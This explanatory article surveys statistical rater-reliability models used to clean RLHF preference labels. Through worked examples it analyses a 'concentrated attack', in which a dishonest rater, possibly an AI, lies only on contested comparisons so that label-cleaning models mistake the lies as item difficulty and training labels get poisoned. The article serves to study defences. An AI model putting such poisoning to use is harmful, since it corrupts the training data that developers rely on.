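# Item difficulty models and attacks on comparisons where honest raters disagree

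## How overlapping labels are used to judge raters

Item difficulty models are statistical models of human labelling. They use a record of who gave which label to which item to estimate how able each rater is and how hard each item is, without access to the right answers. A rater is any person or AI system that labels items. Researchers use these models, and simpler models that ignore difficulty, to clean training labels for machine-learning systems. A dishonest rater may be able to exploit the models by answering honestly wherever the answer is clear and lying only where honest raters disagree anyway. The fitted model might then attribute the extra disagreement to hard items.

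In practice, the problem matters most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train language models on people's judgements of their output.

### Comparisons and reward models

RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. So for each item, called a comparison, a developer generates two responses to one prompt and asks a rater which is better.

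The developer uses many comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response w beats response l is σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are their scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the labelled winners tend to score higher, and the developer then uses the scores to train the language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes the reward model as a stand-in for the raters, who may themselves be language models. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. With either approach, a wrong label pushes the trained model towards favouring the worse response.

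*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection in unusual detail. The team, at Nvidia, took prompts from real conversations with chatbots and paired responses from two of 17 language models for each prompt. Raters compared the responses on a six-grade scale, from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions produced over 40,000 comparisons. Commercial developers buy similar data from vendors and publish little about it. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most public evidence on how to check raters therefore comes from a handful of research datasets.

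Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each comparison independently. One reason to collect several judgements is that the same person may answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it gives an idea of how noisy an honest label can be.

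Overlap also lets a developer check raters against one another. The direct way to check a rater is with a gold question, an item with a known answer that the developer mixes in without telling the raters. Somebody has to establish that answer first, and the developer pays for labels that add nothing new to the dataset. An open-ended request, such as one for a story or advice, may have no answer to establish.

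### Where majority voting fails

The simplest use of overlapping labels is to accept the label most raters chose. This works if most raters are right most of the time and each item has enough votes, but it counts every rater equally. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the drawback with three workers who judged whether pairs of product listings described the same product. Two of the six pairs were true matches. The majority rejected one of them and the vote was tied on the other, although one worker had all six right. That worker had also agreed with the majority more often than the other two had, so the votes alone gave some evidence of which worker to trust.

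Latent-truth models use overlapping labels to estimate the correct answers and each rater's reliability together, because each estimate depends on the other. The truth is called "latent" because nobody observes it. The oldest such model still in wide use is from Dawid and Skene (1979). In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, they wanted to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when the patient's true response was unavailable.

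### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a small table of error rates. For every possible true label, the table holds the probability that the rater reports each of the available labels. A rater who favours the left-hand response, for instance, will show more errors when the right-hand one is better. Given the true label, the model treats the raters' votes as independent. The probability that the true label of an item is t is then proportional to

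π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

where π(t) is how common label t is overall, y₁ is the first rater's vote, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that the first rater casts that vote when the truth is t.

The error rates come from expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that estimates the answers, scores the raters against those estimates, reweights their votes, and repeats. A toy case with three raters and four comparisons shows how this works. L means the rater preferred the left response, and R means the rater preferred the right one. Rater B never saw the fourth comparison.

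| Comparison | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | L |
| 2 | R | R | R | R |
| 3 | L | L | R | L |
| 4 | R | – | L | tie |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that each rater has a single reliability p, the chance of a correct label whichever response is better, and that the left and right responses are equally likely to be better. The first estimate of the probability that a response is better is its share of the votes, which is 100% for one response on comparisons 1 and 2, 67% for L on comparison 3, and 50% for each response on comparison 4. A rater's score is the average probability that their votes were right. A scores (1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.5)/4 = 0.79, B scores 0.89 over three comparisons, and C scores 0.71.

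These scores set the weights for the next count. Under the model, a vote has weight ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.34 for A and 0.89 for C. On comparison 4, A now outweighs C by 0.45, so the probability that R is the better response is σ(0.45), or 61%. That estimate raises A's score and lowers C's, which widens the gap between their weights, and the process repeats with each count.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Limit |
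|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of A | 79% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Reliability of B | 89% | 97% | over 99% | 100% |
| Reliability of C | 71% | 61% | 55% | 50% |
| Comparison 3: L is better | 93% | 99% | over 99% | 100% |
| Comparison 4: R is better | 61% | 82% | 94% | 100% |

The tie has gone to A, and C ends with the reliability of a coin toss and a vote weight of zero. Both results rest on one outvoted label, on comparison 3. Four items are far too few to justify such confidence, and practitioners guard against this overconfidence. For example, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two AI raters, starting the loop from 400 human gold labels and adding a prior that favoured accurate raters.

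Without gold labels, the estimation loop usually starts from the majority vote. The starting point matters because the model would fit the votes equally well if every inferred answer were swapped and every good rater were treated as a bad one. Only the assumption that most raters are mostly right selects the sensible version. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) say in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* that pooling answers requires a reliable majority and enough answers per question. They also warn that the Dawid–Skene model estimates error rates poorly when each rater has labelled only a few items.

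### What it means to detect a bad rater

A system of this kind treats a rater as bad when their estimated reliability is low. The developer then gives that rater's votes less weight or removes the rater, usually along with all of their labels. Neither step depends on the rater's motive, so an honest rater with unusual taste can score badly, and a dishonest one stays if their score is ordinary.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, ran the Dawid–Skene model on preference data to estimate each rater's reliability, then weighted votes by it. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons from 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.65 on a 0–1 scale, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to raters who had labelled very few items. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes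 weighting each rater's contribution to reward model training by a reliability score, but one based on how consistently the rater answers.

Vendors also remove people outright. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier Nvidia dataset, the vendor discarded labels from raters it deemed untrusted or who persistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three votes that agreed best on each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those three were far apart. All the filtering together removed about half of the annotations. They then report a weighted kappa of 0.89, on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which looked for disagreement, measured 0.27 on MultiPref and 0.39 on HelpSteer2. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, since the datasets differ, but high published agreement is weak evidence of how much raters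 disagreed before filtering.

Reliability estimates work well against crude cheating. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) scores raters on tasks with two possible labels by adding their hit rates on the two kinds of item, subtracting one, and squaring the result. A rater who guesses scores 0. A perfect rater scores 1, and so does one who inverts every answer, because those answers carry full information once the pattern is known. EM reverses them automatically, because it gives a negative vote weight to a rater whose reliability is below one half.

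Experiments support this for comparisons. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added fake raters to a dataset in which people had judged which of two faces was older. The fake raters chose at random, always favoured one side, or reversed the true answer, and one test mixed all three types. Methods that estimate each rater's competence ranked the faces best even when fake raters made up 44% of the pool, while most methods without such estimates got much worse. However, none of the fake raters varied their honesty depending on the item.

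### The attacker

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, sort attackers by goal and knowledge. Untargeted attackers want as many wrong labels as possible, while targeted attackers care only about certain items. The least informed attackers see only their own assigned items, while the most informed know the inference method and everyone else's answers. Tahmasebian and colleagues also observe that most reliability models easily catch constant wrong answers, so a sensible attacker mixes in correct ones.

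The attacker considered here belongs to a minority of raters and can tell, or at least guess, which comparisons are contested, meaning that honest raters disagree on them for any reason. Seeing other people's votes would help, but a rater can often judge from the text alone that two responses are about equally good or that a question divides people. The attacker may want to make labels wrong in general or to push them in a chosen direction, such as towards responses that favour a product or a political view. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the second motive as an ordinary incentive problem, in which raters misreport so that the finished model reflects their own beliefs and goals.

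In a concentrated attack, a rater answers honestly on clear items and dishonestly on contested ones. This shows up differently in overlapping labels than inverting every answer does. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose that 80 of 100 comparisons are clear and 20 are contested, and that an honest rater matches the accepted label on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the contested ones.

| Rater | Matches on 80 clear | Matches on 20 contested | Overall | Vote weight |
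|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 76 | 12 | 88% | 1.99 |
| Inverts every answer | 4 | 8 | 12% | −1.99 |
| Concentrated attack | 76 | 8 | 84% | 1.66 |

The inverter's votes count at full weight, but against the inverter's purpose. The concentrated attacker loses four points and keeps most of an honest rater's weight. An attacker who could foresee the accepted label on every contested comparison, and always opposed it, would fall to 76%. None of these figures uses an estimate of difficulty. The attacker gains because contested comparisons are few and honest raters often miss the accepted label on them too.

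A model that includes item difficulty might excuse the attacker further. The Dawid–Skene model doesn't include it, and assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item with a given true label. Huang and colleagues nevertheless write that their reliability scores account for difficulty, so that people who labelled many ambiguous comparisons are not unfairly penalised. This is partly right, because EM scores votes against probabilities. If the model gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, a rater who chose the less likely one gets credit for 0.4 of a correct answer. At 99% and 1%, that rater gets only 0.01. But this leniency lasts only while the answer stays uncertain, and as the toy case showed, repeated passes can turn an even split into near certainty. For the leniency to last, the model must give each item its own difficulty, as GLAD does.

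The argument that a concentrated attack escapes, and does harm, then rests on five premises.

1. When raters disagree about an item, the fitted model attributes the disagreement to the item's difficulty and not to bad raters.
2. Errors on items that the model rates as hard therefore barely lower a rater's estimated ability.
3. Detection rests on that estimate. A developer who also uses gold questions, or looks at which way a rater's errors point, has evidence that the estimate leaves out.
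4. A few dishonest votes are enough to overturn the accepted label on a contested comparison, because the honest votes there nearly cancel out.
5. The overturned labels matter to the model trained on them. They cannot if the developer discards contested comparisons before training, and they may matter little if the two responses were almost equally good to begin with.

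## Models that estimate ability and difficulty together

GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties, gives each item its own difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues proposed it in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009) to combine image labels from paid strangers on the internet. It handles items with two possible labels, so it also fits comparisons.

Each rater has an ability α, which can be any number, and each item has a clarity β, which is always positive. The probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

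P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)) = σ(αβ)

The product αβ is therefore the log-odds of a correct label, ln(p/(1 − p)), the same quantity used as a vote weight in the Dawid–Skene example. The probability of a correct label approaches 1 for any rater with positive ability as β grows, and approaches 1/2 for every rater as β falls towards zero. A rater with α = 0 guesses on every item, and a rater with negative α tends to give the wrong label.

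Since β is positive, αβ always has the same sign as α. A rater with positive ability is therefore right more than half the time on every item, however hard, and one with negative ability is right less than half the time on every item. No value of α describes a concentrated attacker, who is accurate on clear items but right less than half the time on contested ones.

### Fitting GLAD to the votes

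EM fits GLAD by alternating between two steps, as it does for the Dawid–Skene model. The E-step holds the abilities and clarities fixed and computes how probable each label is. A correct vote has probability σ(αβ) and a wrong one 1 − σ(αβ), and the first divided by the second is e^(αβ). Each vote therefore adds αβ to the log-odds of the label it supports. If left and right are equally likely to be better, the log-odds that left is better are

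β × (total α of raters who voted left − total α of raters who voted right)

Clarity (β) multiplies the whole bracket, so it affects how confident the result is but never which response wins. Suppose rater A, with ability 2, votes for the right-hand response, while B and C, each with ability 0.8, vote for the left-hand one. The right-hand response wins by 2β − 1.6β = 0.4β, so the probability that it is better is 69% when β = 2 and 52% when β = 0.2.

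The M-step holds those label probabilities fixed and adjusts the parameters. Let q be the probability, taken from the E-step, that a given vote was correct. The slope of the expected log-likelihood is then

- for a rater's ability: the sum of β × (q − σ(αβ)) over the items they labelled
- for an item's clarity: the sum of α × (q − σ(αβ)) over the raters who labelled it

Each bracket is the difference between the probability that the vote is right and the probability implied by the current parameters. No formula gives the best values directly, so Whitehill and colleagues use gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that increase the objective. Because of the factor β in the first sum, a vote on an unclear item changes a rater's estimated ability less than a vote on a clear one.

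Priors keep the estimates reasonable when there are few votes. Whitehill and colleagues gave both α and the logarithm of β a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Under these priors, a typical rater is right on a typical item 94% of the time, and about one rater in six has negative ability. A developer who doubts that so many raters are malicious can choose a prior that makes negative values much less likely. The developer can also include gold questions by fixing the label probabilities of those items at the known answers, which should improve the other estimates.

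We can see how a split vote affects clarity by fixing every rater's ability at 1, using these priors, and repeating the two steps for a single comparison until the estimates converge.

| Votes | Estimated clarity β | Chance that a rater of ability 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.7 | 94% |
| 4–0 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 3–1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 2–2 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 5–5 | 0.7 | 68% |

Disagreement lowers the estimated clarity, as the first premise of the argument for escape requires. But four votes are too few to bring clarity near zero. Even when they split evenly, the prior keeps a typical rater's expected accuracy at 74%. Preference datasets often have only three to five votes per comparison, so this is the usual situation.

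### Difficulty in test theory

GLAD adapts an older family of models from educational testing, known as item response theory (IRT). An examiner knows the right answers and wants to measure the pupils and the questions. In the Rasch model, which dates from 1960, a pupil of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). The two-parameter model, σ(a(θ − b)), adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the question separates pupils above its difficulty from those below. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor g:

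P(correct) = g + (1 − g) × σ(a(θ − b))

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted all three models to labels without giving the models the right answers, and compared them with GLAD. They point out that GLAD's item parameter differs from difficulty in test theory. Setting b = 0 in the two-parameter model gives GLAD, with a in place of β, so GLAD's clarity is a discrimination. It changes the curve's steepness, while b moves the curve sideways.

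The difference shows on hard items. The table compares a strong rater with ability 2 and a weak rater with ability 0.5 on four items. The items have Rasch difficulties of −2, 0, 2 and 4 and GLAD clarities of 2, 1, 0.25 and 0.05, chosen so that the strong rater has the same accuracy under both models on each of the first two items. The three-parameter rows use a = 1 and a floor of one half, the natural value for a choice between two labels.

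| Chance of a correct label | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch, strong rater | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Rasch, weak rater | 92% | 62% | 18% | 3% |
| GLAD, strong rater | 98% | 88% | 62% | 52% |
| GLAD, weak rater | 73% | 62% | 53% | 51% |
| Three-parameter, strong rater | 99% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| Three-parameter, weak rater | 96% | 81% | 59% | 51% |

Under the Rasch model, accuracy on hard items falls below one half. This makes sense if hard items mislead people. When one response is fluent and wrong and the other is clumsy and right, most honest raters may choose the first, and the least knowledgeable will do so most often. GLAD allows hard items to confuse honest raters but not to mislead them. The three-parameter model rules out misleading items only if its floor on accuracy is at least one half. Wullschleger and colleagues used a prior with a mean floor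 of 20%.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, raise a different objection to GLAD. Following Rasch, they hold that a comparison of two raters should not depend on which items those raters labeled. The log-odds of the strong and weak raters differ by 1.5 on every item in the Rasch model, but by 1.5β in GLAD, which is 3 on the easy item and 0.075 on the very hard one. Their own model keeps the additive form, summing a table of error tendencies for the rater and another for the item. Without the item tables, it is the Dawid–Skene model.

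Because the Rasch model adds where GLAD multiplies, difficulty can also change which option wins the vote under Rasch, but not under GLAD. A vote under the Rasch model has weight θ − b. Take A, B and C again, with abilities 2, 0.8 and 0.8, and suppose A votes for the right option while B and C vote for the left. The right option is then ahead by 0.4 + b. On an easy item with b = −1, the left option is better with probability 65%. On a hard item with b = 1, the right option is better with probability 80%, because B and C would be wrong more often than not on such an item, so their votes count slightly against the option they chose.

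This freedom makes some votes ambiguous. Suppose that five raters, all with ability 1, split 4–1 for left. Left may be better and the item fairly easy, with b = −0.39, so that 80% of such raters get it right. Or right may be better and the item hard, with b = 2.39, so that 80% get it wrong. Both explanations fit the votes equally well. Only a prior that favours moderate difficulties, or a difference in ability between the two sides, can distinguish them.

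### Label-flip symmetry

A similar ambiguity affects whole datasets. As with the Dawid–Skene model, swapping every inferred label leaves GLAD's fit unchanged if every α also changes sign, since σ(−αβ) = 1 − σ(αβ). The same is true of the Rasch and two-parameter models if every ability and every b change sign. A guessing floor breaks the exact symmetry because it raises only the probability of a correct answer.

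The usual remedy is again to start from the majority vote. Wullschleger and colleagues also set each rater's initial ability between −1 and 1 according to how often the rater agreed with the majority. They set each item's initial difficulty to the variance of its votes minus the average variance across items, so a split vote counts as a sign of a hard item from the first pass.

GLAD's prior has a similar effect because it makes positive abilities more likely than negative ones. Whitehill and colleagues also checked whether the starting point affected the result. Over 50 runs on simulated data from 20 raters, 85.74% of inferred labels were correct on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.024 percentage points. However, every run started with abilities between 0 and 4, so none began on the side of the symmetry where abilities have the wrong sign.

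Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, remove the second solution. Their full model adds difficulty, discrimination and guessing to the Dawid–Skene model, and gives each rater one accuracy for positive items and another for negative ones. Without a constraint, the posterior distribution has two peaks, one for each side of the symmetry. Han and colleagues therefore require each rater's two accuracies on an item of average difficulty to add up to more than 100%, so a rater can be close to guessing but not worse.

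GLAD can give a negative ability to an attacker who inverts their votes, which makes those votes useful evidence. Under the constraint, the model can at best treat the attacker as a guesser, whose votes count for almost nothing. Han and colleagues accept this because they consider raters who do worse than chance unrealistic in ordinary crowdsourcing.

### How GLAD performed in its first tests

Whitehill and colleagues ran one simulation to isolate the effect of difficulty. Fifty simulated raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. All raters were always right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4%, and majority voting 11.2%.

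The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, which must be a mistake. With about 48 good raters, the majority would almost never be wrong. The reverse ratio, about two good raters to 48 bad ones, would give majority voting an error of about 10%, close to the reported figure.

With that correction, GLAD's advantage can be explained by how it weights raters' votes. Over all images, a bad rater is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, so the Dawid–Skene model gives a good rater's vote about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, where the weights matter, the proper ratio is about eighteen to one. GLAD can match that ratio because it can attribute raters' perfect record on easy images to those images' very high clarity and estimate ability from the hard ones.

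The bad raters in this simulation resemble a concentrated attacker in that all their errors fall on hard items. GLAD still separated them from good raters well enough to halve the error of the Dawid–Skene model. In GLAD, answering easy items perfectly is not enough to get a high ability estimate. But each bad rater labelled 500 hard images, which gave evidence of their low ability, and every rater labelled every image. The bad raters also guessed on hard images, whereas an attacker would lie.

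The tests on real labels were smaller. In one, 20 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, which involve the muscle around the eyes and usually signal enjoyment. Two certified experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD's labels matched the experts' on 78.12% of the photographs, compared with 71.88% for majority voting, a difference of ten photographs. Whitehill and colleagues did not report a result for the Dawid–Skene model on this task, so the gain may come mostly from weighting the raters rather than from estimating difficulty.

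They then added artificial labels to the 3,572 real ones. Up to 5,000 random labels hurt GLAD much less than they hurt majority voting. In the adversarial test, they added up to 750 labels from simulated raters who tended to give the opposite of the true label on every image. Majority voting became much less accurate, while GLAD gave those raters negative abilities and reversed their votes. The test shows that GLAD handles this consistent inversion, which its formula can represent exactly, but gives no evidence about raters who invert only the hard images.

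### Later tests on real labels

In later studies, modelling difficulty has not always improved the inferred labels. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 16 real two-class datasets by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that good results on a common class don't mask errors on a rare one. GLAD, which models difficulty, averaged 0.812, compared with 0.844 for the Dawid–Skene model, which does not, and 0.809 for majority voting. On the two datasets with fewer than five labels per item, GLAD averaged 0.732 and majority voting 0.786.

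GLAD's single ability per rater may explain part of its deficit. Singer and colleagues prove that this makes the model treat each rater as equally accurate on both classes of any given item. The restriction does harm when raters look for rare defects, since many people miss defects but seldom report one that isn't there. It should do less harm in comparisons, where the classes are "left is better" and "right is better". Han and colleagues recommend a single accuracy per rater for such choices, where neither label is the positive one. Raters who favour one side of the screen would still violate the restriction.

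Han and colleagues found better evidence that difficulty affects real votes. They fitted their models to two datasets. In one, five dentists looked for decay in about 4,000 X-rays, and in the other, nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence implied another. They then generated artificial votes from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones. The Dawid–Skene model produced too many items with middling vote counts. Real votes were closer to unanimous on most items, as happens when errors are concentrated on a few hard ones. Models with difficulty and separate accuracies for the two classes matched the vote counts better, and the version with a discrimination parameter but no guessing parameter predicted held-out votes best on both datasets. To some extent, then, it is normal for a rater's errors to fall mainly on hard items.

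Wullschleger and colleagues studied how well such models recover abilities and difficulties without the right answers. They used six datasets with independent reference labels, ranging from 560 sentence pairs to 50,000 images. They fitted each model twice, once with the reference labels and once without, and measured the correlation between the two sets of estimates. Ability estimates agreed closely on every dataset except one. Difficulty estimates agreed less closely and less consistently. Discrimination was harder to recover than difficulty, and the guessing floor was the hardest of all.

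The exception for ability, an image dataset called CIFAR10N, had only three labels per image, the fewest of the six datasets and close to the number developers collect for each comparison. The correlations show only how much a model loses when it is fitted without the correct answers, so they leave open whether the estimated difficulty reflects the item or the people who happened to label it. A dishonest vote could raise the estimated difficulty in both fits.

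IRT models ranked first for their inferred labels on four of the six datasets, by small margins. Modelling difficulty affected confidence more visibly. For film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the mean squared error of the inferred probabilities was 0.069 for GLAD and 0.076 for the Dawid–Skene model. For the sentence pairs, it was 0.055 and 0.066 respectively. GLAD was also better calibrated on both datasets, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right.

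Wullschleger and colleagues also replaced the labels of up to half the raters on one dataset, which asked people to tell similar-looking animal species apart. The Dawid–Skene model did better than the IRT models when there were few such raters and worse when there were many. The paper describes these raters as adversarial, but their labels were random on this dataset, which had 15 species. Wullschleger and colleagues also caution that someone who holds a valid minority view may receive a low ability estimate, and this applies to every model discussed here.

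### From labels to rewards

The models so far treat each item separately. For comparisons, a developer can instead estimate a reward for each response, as the Bradley–Terry model does, together with a competence for each rater. Shejole and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a rater of competence c prefers response w to response l with probability

σ(c × (r_w − r_l))

A competence of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 gives random choice, and −1 gives systematically inverted preferences. This is equivalent to GLAD with competence in place of α and the size of the reward gap in place of β, while the sign of the gap indicates which response is better. As in GLAD, a rater with positive competence prefers the better response more than half the time, however small the gap.

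One difference is that rewards can link comparisons. If A scores 2 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A scores 3 more than C, so the votes on two pairs help determine how clear the third should be. In FaceAge, the dataset of face pairs that Shejole and colleagues used, each face appears in about 55 comparisons on average. Preference data for language models often contains just one comparison for each pair of responses. The reward gaps are then independent of each other, and the model reduces to GLAD, unless a network computes the rewards from the text.

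Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, handles unreliable raters differently. A rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability η and the reversed model otherwise:

P(w preferred to l) = η × σ(r_w − r_l) + (1 − η) × σ(r_l − r_w)

At η = 0.5 the rater chooses at random. The two formulas give similar results when the gap is small but differ when it is large, as the table shows for a mediocre rater under each formula.

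| Reward gap | Boltzmann-rational, c = 0.5 | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 53% |
| 1 | 62% | 64% |
| 4 | 88% | 79% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% |

The Boltzmann-rational rater is unsure about close comparisons but gets obvious ones right. The Crowd-BT rater reverses one answer in five, however obvious the comparison. A concentrated attacker lies only when the gap between the two items is small.

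To fit the Boltzmann-rational model, Shejole and colleagues developed an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. It introduces an auxiliary random variable for each comparison, which turns the awkward logistic likelihood into a quadratic one. Competences and rewards then take turns. With the rewards fixed, each rater's competence has a direct formula:

c = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

Here d is the current reward of the response the rater chose minus that of the one they rejected, and κ is a weight of at most 1/4 that the algorithm computes from the previous pass. In practice a prior adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls the estimated competences of raters with few comparisons towards zero. With the competences fixed, the algorithm finds the rewards by solving a system of linear equations. The symmetry appears again, because reversing the sign of every reward and every competence leaves the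 likelihood unchanged. BoRaEM starts each rater at a competence of 0.8, which assumes that most raters are honest. Crowd-BT originally used gold questions to set the starting values.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls from one pass to the next and that the algorithm converges to a stationary point. They also prove that, within each pass, any local optimum lies near the best one, up to an error term. This second result assumes that raters and items are paired at random, that the number of comparisons is of the order of raters times items, and that rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. FaceAge, with 4,091 raters and 9,150 faces, would need tens of millions of comparisons but has about 250,000. With rewards in that range, even a perfect rater would prefer the better response at most 55% of the time. The guarantees therefore concern the optimisation under idealised conditions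 and do not establish that the estimated competences are right, least of all for raters who depart from the model.

Modelling rater competence barely improved accuracy on the original FaceAge data. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of face pairs correctly, and the plain Bradley–Terry model 79.01%. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed gold questions. Those questions were pairs with a large age gap, so a concentrated attacker would have passed them. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did best with 70.02%, followed by BoRaEM with 69.59% and Bradley–Terry with 68.04%.

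Methods that estimate raters' competence did far better than those that do not in simulations where competences were drawn evenly from −1 to 1, so that about half the raters tended to invert comparisons. When Shejole and colleagues drew competences from 0 to 1 and supplied few comparisons, the simpler methods did better, because the extra parameters were hard to estimate. Each fake rater they added to FaceAge received as many comparisons as a real rater did on average. The adversaries among these fake raters did not vary their honesty with the age gap, so a single negative competence describes them well, which made the test favourable to the model.

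Both reward models also assume that competent, honest raters disagree only when the reward gap is small, so under both, every contested comparison must be a near tie. Neither formula can represent two responses that honest raters find far apart in quality but rank in opposite orders.

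## Why honest raters disagree about a comparison

Honest raters can disagree about a comparison for at least four reasons, and not all of them are difficulty in the ordinary sense. GLAD, however, attributes any disagreement that rater ability doesn't explain to low clarity, and the reward models attribute it to a small reward gap.

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement in language tasks into properties of the data, the task and the raters. Disagreement about a comparison also depends on whether a right answer exists.

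### Four causes of a split vote

In a near tie, the two responses are almost equally good. Suppose a user types "Hello", and the responses are "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and "Hello! What can I do for you?" A rater has almost no basis for picking a winner. The accurate verdict is that the responses are equal, so neither answer is correct if the developer accepts only "left" or "right".

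A hidden difference is a real gap in quality that raters easily miss. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list. Both responses look fine, but one mishandles lists of even length, returning one of the two middle numbers instead of their average. A right answer exists, and a rater who runs both programs on 1, 2, 3 and 10 will find it. *Diverging Preferences* gives a real example from HelpSteer2, where one response to a question about finding a generator of a mathematical group recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers.

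When a criterion is open, the instructions don't settle what raters should judge. Suppose a student writes that they have failed an exam. One response sets out a revision plan, the other consoles them, and raters must choose the more helpful one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The comparison has a right answer only once the developer chooses a reading. A user's request can also be open. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other imitated the command prompt.

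Finally, raters may understand the question the same way but want different things. A user in MultiPref asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other 53. If the instructions ask which answer the rater would rather receive, people who like detail and people who like brevity can choose differently and both be correct, so no single choice is right for every rater. The developer can still ask what share of users would prefer the short response.

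Clearer instructions can define a criterion that was left open, but they can't make raters want the same thing. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats vague guidelines as a flaw in the task's design, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers shouldn't try to remove differences in what raters want. The cause of a disagreement also affects how much a changed label harms the trained model, since reversing the preference between two equally good greetings does little harm.

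### One split, four explanations

Suppose ten raters split 6–4 in favour of the left-hand response. The table shows one way each cause could produce that vote, using assumed percentages.

| Cause | What the raters do | Chance that a rater votes left | Chance of exactly 6–4 for left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | All pick at random | 50% | 21% |
| Hidden difference | 20% find the flaw in the right-hand response, and the rest guess | 60% | 25% |
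| Open criterion | 60% read "helpful" in the sense that favours left | 60% | 25% |
| Different wants | 60% like short answers, and left is shorter | 60% | 25% |

The vote is very weak evidence against a near tie, because it is only 1.2 times as likely under the other three explanations. A 600–400 split among a thousand raters would rule out random choice, but it couldn't distinguish those three explanations from each other, because under each of them a newly recruited rater has the same 60% chance of voting left.

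GLAD can't tell them apart either. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2022) describes it as "feature-blind" because it estimates an item's difficulty from the labels alone. If the same ten raters cast the same votes on all four comparisons, GLAD would give all four the same clarity.

### What could tell the causes apart

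A developer can't determine why raters split on a comparison from its votes alone. The table shows what four kinds of evidence should look like in simple cases.

| Evidence | Near tie | Hidden difference | Open criterion | Different wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts examine both responses | They call it a tie | They converge on the better response | They agree once the developer fixes the criterion | They stay split |
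| The same rater judges again later | Votes often change | Votes change if the rater was guessing | Votes mostly stay the same | Votes mostly stay the same |
| Raters may declare a tie | Many do | Those who missed the flaw may do so | Few do | Few do |
| Features of the responses | Few differences that matter | An error in one response | Strengths on different criteria | Differences in length, format or tone |

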